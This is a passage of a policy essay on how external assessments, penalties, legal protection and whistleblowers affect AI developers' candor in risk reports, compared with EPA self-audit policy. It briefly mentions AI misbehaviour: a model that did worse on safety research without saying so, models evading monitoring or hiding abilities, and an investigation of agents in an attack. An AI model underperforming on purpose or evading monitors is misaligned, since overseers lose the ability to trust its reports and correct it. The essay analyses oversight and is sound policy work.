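METR and Redwood Research later investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but early drafts of their report had gaps, and OpenAI let them return, for a total of six days. They also asked for more complete records. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

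These exercises improved a company's safeguards and the assessors' own findings. A stronger sign of candor would be a developer publishing a higher risk estimate than the one in its draft because a reviewer had objected. Developers could easily keep a record of such changes by giving reviewers dated drafts and letting them publish the differences.

### How much should assessors publish?

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for disclosing a review: saying nothing, stating that it took place, publishing a summary, or publishing a detailed report with the evidence. Developers may be more willing to host assessors and give them deeper access if the assessors publish less. This argument is stronger while hosting is voluntary, because a developer that invites scrutiny takes risks that its rivals avoid.

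Companies may be less willing to let outsiders examine them without confidentiality, just as they may be less candid in what they write. This is plausible, and Anthropic and OpenAI both insisted on some right to redact. But both also agreed to publication, so they evidently did not need complete secrecy. They had already publicly promised to host assessors and had signed a White House accord on working with outside evaluators, so refusing would have been awkward. A developer that had made no such promise might demand more privacy.

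In Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, and the dirtiest plants were probably overrepresented among them. Voluntary AI assessments could likewise miss the developers with the most to hide. Guaranteeing privacy might persuade some of them to take part, but requiring participation by law would be more reliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and assessors would tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

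METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster, but for this assessment it had the right to redact any non-public information.

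METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind the conclusions. Its word is worth more than Anthropic's alone, because METR saw the evidence and did not write the claims it was assessing. But both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret some of that evidence, so other experts would especially want to see it for themselves.

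Charnock and colleagues suggest giving a government body a largely unredacted version of the assessors' report when a particularly serious problem remains unresolved. If supervisors received such reports routinely, they could compare them with the developer's own confidential filings. A developer that expected this comparison would have a good reason to disclose any weakness its assessors had found, even though the public would read neither document.

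### Can the assessors afford to be blunt?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client's employees might have to withdraw from the audit.

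Disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff, and making assessors wait before they take a job at a company they assessed can help with the problem of friendship between assessors and company staff, but assessors still depend on the company for access. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR would lose information it can't get elsewhere, so METR has a reason to keep Anthropic reasonably happy.

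Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic too, since it announced the arrangement as proof of its openness and METR could tell the public that it had ended. It is mildly reassuring that METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, which a timid assessor might have played down. A harder test will come if METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagrees.

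The shortage of qualified assessors makes most remedies harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to assign them at random. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. With only a handful of organizations to choose from, random assignment would often select the same ones, and rotation would be difficult too. Scarcity gives a well-known assessor some bargaining power, because a developer that dropped it would struggle to find an equally respected replacement. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight by a regulator.

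New funding should ease the staff shortage. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Training people will probably take longer than raising the money. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science of evaluation itself, which more staff would not settle.

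Each outside assessor also adds another place from which secrets can leak. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's computers in its offices may be safer than testing a model remotely, because the material does not have to leave the building.

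The risk that a court will order disclosure is harder to control. Charnock and colleagues point out that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. That risk may make a developer's staff more guarded with assessors.

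## Do penalties, legal protection and insiders make firms more candid?

The law can discourage companies from being candid, because an admission in a risk report may become evidence in a lawsuit or give a regulator a reason to act. Penalties for false statements can counter this effect. Whether they outweigh it depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

Suppose that admitting a risk would cost a company A, and that concealing it would bring a penalty F if someone found out, which happens with probability p. A company that cared only about money would admit the risk if

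A ≤ p × F.

An AI developer might lose $20 million in business by admitting a risk. If the penalty for concealment is $1 million, the developer saves money by concealing the risk even if it is certain to get caught. If the penalty is 3% of turnover and the developer's turnover is $30 billion, the penalty is $900 million, and admitting the risk is cheaper on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 2.2%.

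The rule slightly understates how well penalties work, because a developer that gets caught usually loses the business as well. Including that loss changes the condition to A ≤ p × (F + A). The $1 million penalty can then work, but only if the chance of getting caught is above 95%. The threshold for the larger penalty hardly changes.

### The actual penalties

Those two penalties are the real maximums in California and the European Union. The table applies the simple rule to them, to the penalties in New York's law, and to those in earlier versions of both state bills.

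| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of getting caught that makes a $20 million admission worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53 before its final amendments | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No chance is high enough |
| Earlier version of the RAISE Act | $10 million, then $30 million | 67%, for later violations only |
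| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2.2%, at a turnover of $30 billion |

The figures for the earlier bills come from the California Assembly committee's analysis and from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Even California's original cap would have been too low for this admission.

The state caps apply to each violation, so a developer that repeated a false claim in several documents might be fined several times. Even if California caught every violation, it would take at least 20 for the fines to outweigh an admission that cost $20 million. The European figure is also a maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider how serious the infringement was and keep the fine proportionate. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the threshold would rise from 2.2% to 22%.

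SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban appears to cover the confidential summaries too, because it isn't limited to public statements. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban and exemption.

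The exemption for honest mistakes was a concession to developers, but it probably makes them more candid. A developer that publishes a precise estimate is more likely to be proved wrong than one that calls a risk "acceptable", so if honest mistakes brought fines, careful lawyers would remove the estimates.

Even with the exemption, a ban on falsehood does little to prevent boilerplate, which is rarely false. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the ban might discourage developers from talking about catastrophic risk. One thought it would do more good than harm if developers also had to give enough detail. That seems right, and it makes SB 53's lack of detailed content standards a bigger problem than it first appears. Under the European rule, the Commission can also fine a developer for supplying "incomplete" information.

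### Who could catch a false report?

In California, only the attorney general can sue over a false statement, but developers send their confidential summaries to a different agency, Cal OES. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports and employees' complaints to other agencies, but doesn't mention passing on the summaries. The attorney general may therefore never read a misleading summary, which makes p small as well as F.

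New York's arrangement makes it more likely that a firm will be punished for lying, because the state's new office may send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. But this also makes honesty riskier, since a frank summary could reach a prosecutor.

In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT suggests that large developers consider negotiating a less frequent schedule for these summaries. Filing fewer summaries means less work and fewer chances to say something false. DWT also warns that both state laws could be targeted by federal efforts to override state regulation of AI, so even the small fines may not last.

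The simple rule treats a company as one person, but the managers who approve a report don't usually pay the fine. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer conclude in *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) that policies to deter misconduct must take account of how companies pay their managers. At Silicon Valley Bank, pay depended on short-term earnings and not on risk. A manager paid this way might conceal a problem even when the expected fine makes concealment bad for shareholders.

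### Protecting companies that criticize themselves

A government can reduce the legal consequences of admitting a violation instead of raising the penalty for concealing it. In American environmental law, two kinds of statute do this for companies that audit their own compliance. A privilege law keeps the audit report out of court and often away from regulators. An immunity law waives fines for violations that a company finds and reports itself. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993, and within ten years 27 states had adopted privilege, immunity or both.

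Supporters of a legal privilege for environmental audits argue that companies will look harder for problems if nobody can use the results against them. ALEC, a conservative association of state legislators, based its model *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act* on this argument. The act denies the privilege to companies that willfully disregard environmental law or break it repeatedly, and it lets prosecutors ask a judge to review a report in private to determine whether it qualifies.

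The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws because they kept information from the public and made it harder for states to enforce the rules. It told states to encourage self-policing through enforcement policies rather than immunity written into law. State protection doesn't bind federal agencies, and courts have rarely applied a general privilege for self-criticism to compliance audits, according to an article on FindLaw. Hester (2022) calls the outcome a stalemate and considers how courts could develop a privilege themselves.

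The EPA instead chose to forgive part of the penalty without keeping the document secret. EPA (1995) describes a policy, still in force, that reduces fines for companies that promptly report and correct their own violations. If a company meets nine conditions, the EPA now waives the entire part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. The conditions include reporting the violation within 21 days of discovery, usually fixing it within 60, and coming forward before a regulator would have found it. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

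Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by not repairing a filter, and the EPA's penalty would normally recover that amount and add $150,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the EPA catches the violation, the factory pays $200,000. If the factory reports it and meets all nine conditions, it pays at most $50,000, so reporting is cheaper on average once the chance of getting caught passes 25%. With the 75% reduction in the $150,000 portion, the factory pays $87,500, and the threshold is about 44%. With no reduction, it would pay $200,000 either way and have no financial reason to report.

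Economists had worked out the general case for such discounts. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that lower penalties for self-reporting save the authority the effort of identifying people who turn themselves in, and that those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

### Which companies reported themselves?

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), a study of the EPA's policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Both findings fit the simple rule, since recent enforcement makes getting caught seem more likely and immunity makes admitting a violation less risky.

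Another study, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement encouraged companies to report. It compared 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations the EPA had detected. Because it compared whole companies, while Short and Toffel looked at individual facilities, it may have missed the effect of an inspection on the plant that received it.

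The same comparison found that companies were more likely to use the policy for breaches of reporting requirements than for illegal emissions or permit violations. This is a serious weakness. The EPA can waive a fine but not the cost of new equipment or a neighbor's lawsuit, and those costs are likely to be largest for the worst violations. An AI supervisor that offered similar leniency might receive many reports of late paperwork but few of models that evade monitoring.

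Regulators could learn something about companies from their self-reporting. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that reported violations and committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities then had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities with clean records. Facilities with a history of violations showed no such improvement, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them.

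*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), a later version of the paper, concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted. The facilities chose to report, so some managers may already have decided to clean up, and reporting itself may have changed little. That hardly matters to a regulator deciding whom to inspect. The paper's conclusion makes the NAIC's advice that strong insurers may need a lighter review seem more reasonable, provided the commissioner checks an insurer's record and doesn't rely on its description of itself.

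Toffel and Short also explain a drawback of leniency. Regulators can use a voluntary act to identify good companies only if bad companies would lose too much by copying it. The more lenient a regulator is toward companies that confess, the less it can infer about a company from its confession. It still learns about the violation, which may be more valuable.

In related research on hundreds of industrial facilities, Short found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions. According to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she advises regulators to watch companies rather than warn them.

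On balance, this evidence supports forgiving admissions more than keeping them secret. Companies reported violations to the EPA under a policy that expressly rejected a privilege for audit documents, so at least some reports didn't require one. A privilege might still have produced more reports or more thorough audits, but these studies don't isolate its effect well enough to tell. The EPA did make one concession to secrecy by promising not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

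Environmental violations are also easier to define than AI risks. A factory either exceeded its permit or didn't, and it can fix a filter in 60 days. A developer that suspects its model of hiding its abilities may have broken no rule and may not know how to fix the problem.

### The FTC's demands

AI developers have no special privilege for their internal safety documents, and in 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, began asking for them. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026)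 that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Such an inquiry could make employees more careful about what they write. An engineer who would once have written "our monitor probably misses a third of these attacks" may phone a colleague instead, or ask a lawyer to phrase it. The company's risk report would then get worse even if only a supervisor read it, because the people drafting it would have fewer frank written assessments to work from.

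The reply is that a deception inquiry threatens companies whose public statements are more favorable than their internal ones. If a developer tells customers that its monitoring is reliable while its engineers write that it misses a third of attacks, the engineers' memo is evidence against the developer. If the developer had published the engineers' estimate, the memo would not support a deception charge. The threat of a subpoena therefore deters false reassurance, and it is a stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine if the resulting case could cost the company far more.

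Both arguments can be right, because a company can close the gap between its public and internal statements either by publishing more of what its engineers think or by discouraging them from writing it down. An AI developer can't do without internal documents entirely, since its engineers need test results and bug reports to fix their models. It can more easily do without written opinions, such as a researcher's guess that a safeguard will fail within a year. Staff would then be discouraged mainly from recording their beliefs, which are an essential part of candor and harder for an outsider to reconstruct than measurements.

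There is no good measurement yet of how AI companies' internal writing has changed. On November 4, about three weeks after the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, OpenAI published its finding that a model had done worse on safety research without saying so. This is slight evidence against a severe chilling effect. But a company that expects an agency to read its files loses less by publishing their contents, so the inquiry may have encouraged the disclosure.

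The FTC could make developers less reluctant to be candid by following the EPA's example and promising not to penalize them for weaknesses they find, promptly report and fix. It could still pursue developers that make false claims to the public. Developers would have to believe the promise, and the early history of reporting to the FAA suggests that an agency can easily lose that trust.

### Insiders

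An agency can demand documents only if it knows roughly what to ask for, which employees already know. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

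The law also protects employees who report a violation of SB 53. Making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, so an employee who sees one in a confidential summary can report it to the attorney general without having to show that disaster is near. This partly fixes the flaw in California's enforcement, because it gives the attorney general, the only official who can sue, a way to learn about summaries that another office holds.

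The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share each complaint at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those it accuses of wrongdoing.

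California's special whistleblower protection covers only some workers and some disclosures. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, and employees outside safety work have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The special protection doesn't extend to telling a journalist or the public. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

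Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The directive may be of limited use to employees in California, where several of the largest developers do most of their work.

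### Two resignations

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports a response from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

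David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

In these accounts, neither man identifies a particular risk that his company left out of a report. The resignations are therefore good evidence of disagreement inside the companies but weak evidence that the reports were misleading. Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's reports either, because those reports assess present models and he was talking about the next ten years.

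Robinson's departure is more relevant to candor, because the person in charge of writing a report is unusually well placed to know what the drafts said and who changed them. When such a person leaves, the company has to consider what they might say later. It also loses someone who could have objected to the next misleading draft.

### What the threat of a leak changes

Suppose ten employees know about a weakness their company left out of a confidential report, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. With 50 employees, it is about 64%.

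A higher chance of getting caught still achieves little if the penalty is only $1 million. But exposure can cost a company much more than the fine. If the reaction of customers and lawmakers to a cover-up would cost it a further $99 million, the total penalty is $100 million, and an admission that costs $20 million is worthwhile once the chance of a leak reaches 20%. Twelve employees who each have a 2% chance of speaking would be enough. The threat of a leak can therefore make a secret report more candid even if the public never reads it, because the company has to consider how an omission would look if it came out.

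The leak has to be credible. A dated draft with a deleted paragraph is much harder for a company to answer than a vague complaint about culture. Employees who report only to the attorney general may also put less pressure on the company than in the example, because their reports are exempt from public records requests and customers may never hear of them unless the state sues.

A company can respond by telling fewer people. If only three employees know about the weakness, the chance of a leak falls to about 6%, and concealment is again in the company's interest. This could do real damage at an AI developer, where the people who train a model, monitor it and protect it from theft all need to know how it fails. That damage is probably the best deterrent to keeping them uninformed, although a company could still restrict the most embarrassing findings to a small group.

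Confidentiality also weakens the threat because few employees see what their company sends to Cal OES, whereas any employee can compare a public risk report with what they know. An engineer may know all about a weakness without knowing that the summary omits it. Regulators could address this with little added burden by requiring developers to show each confidential summary to the safety staff whose work it describes, before or soon after filing it.
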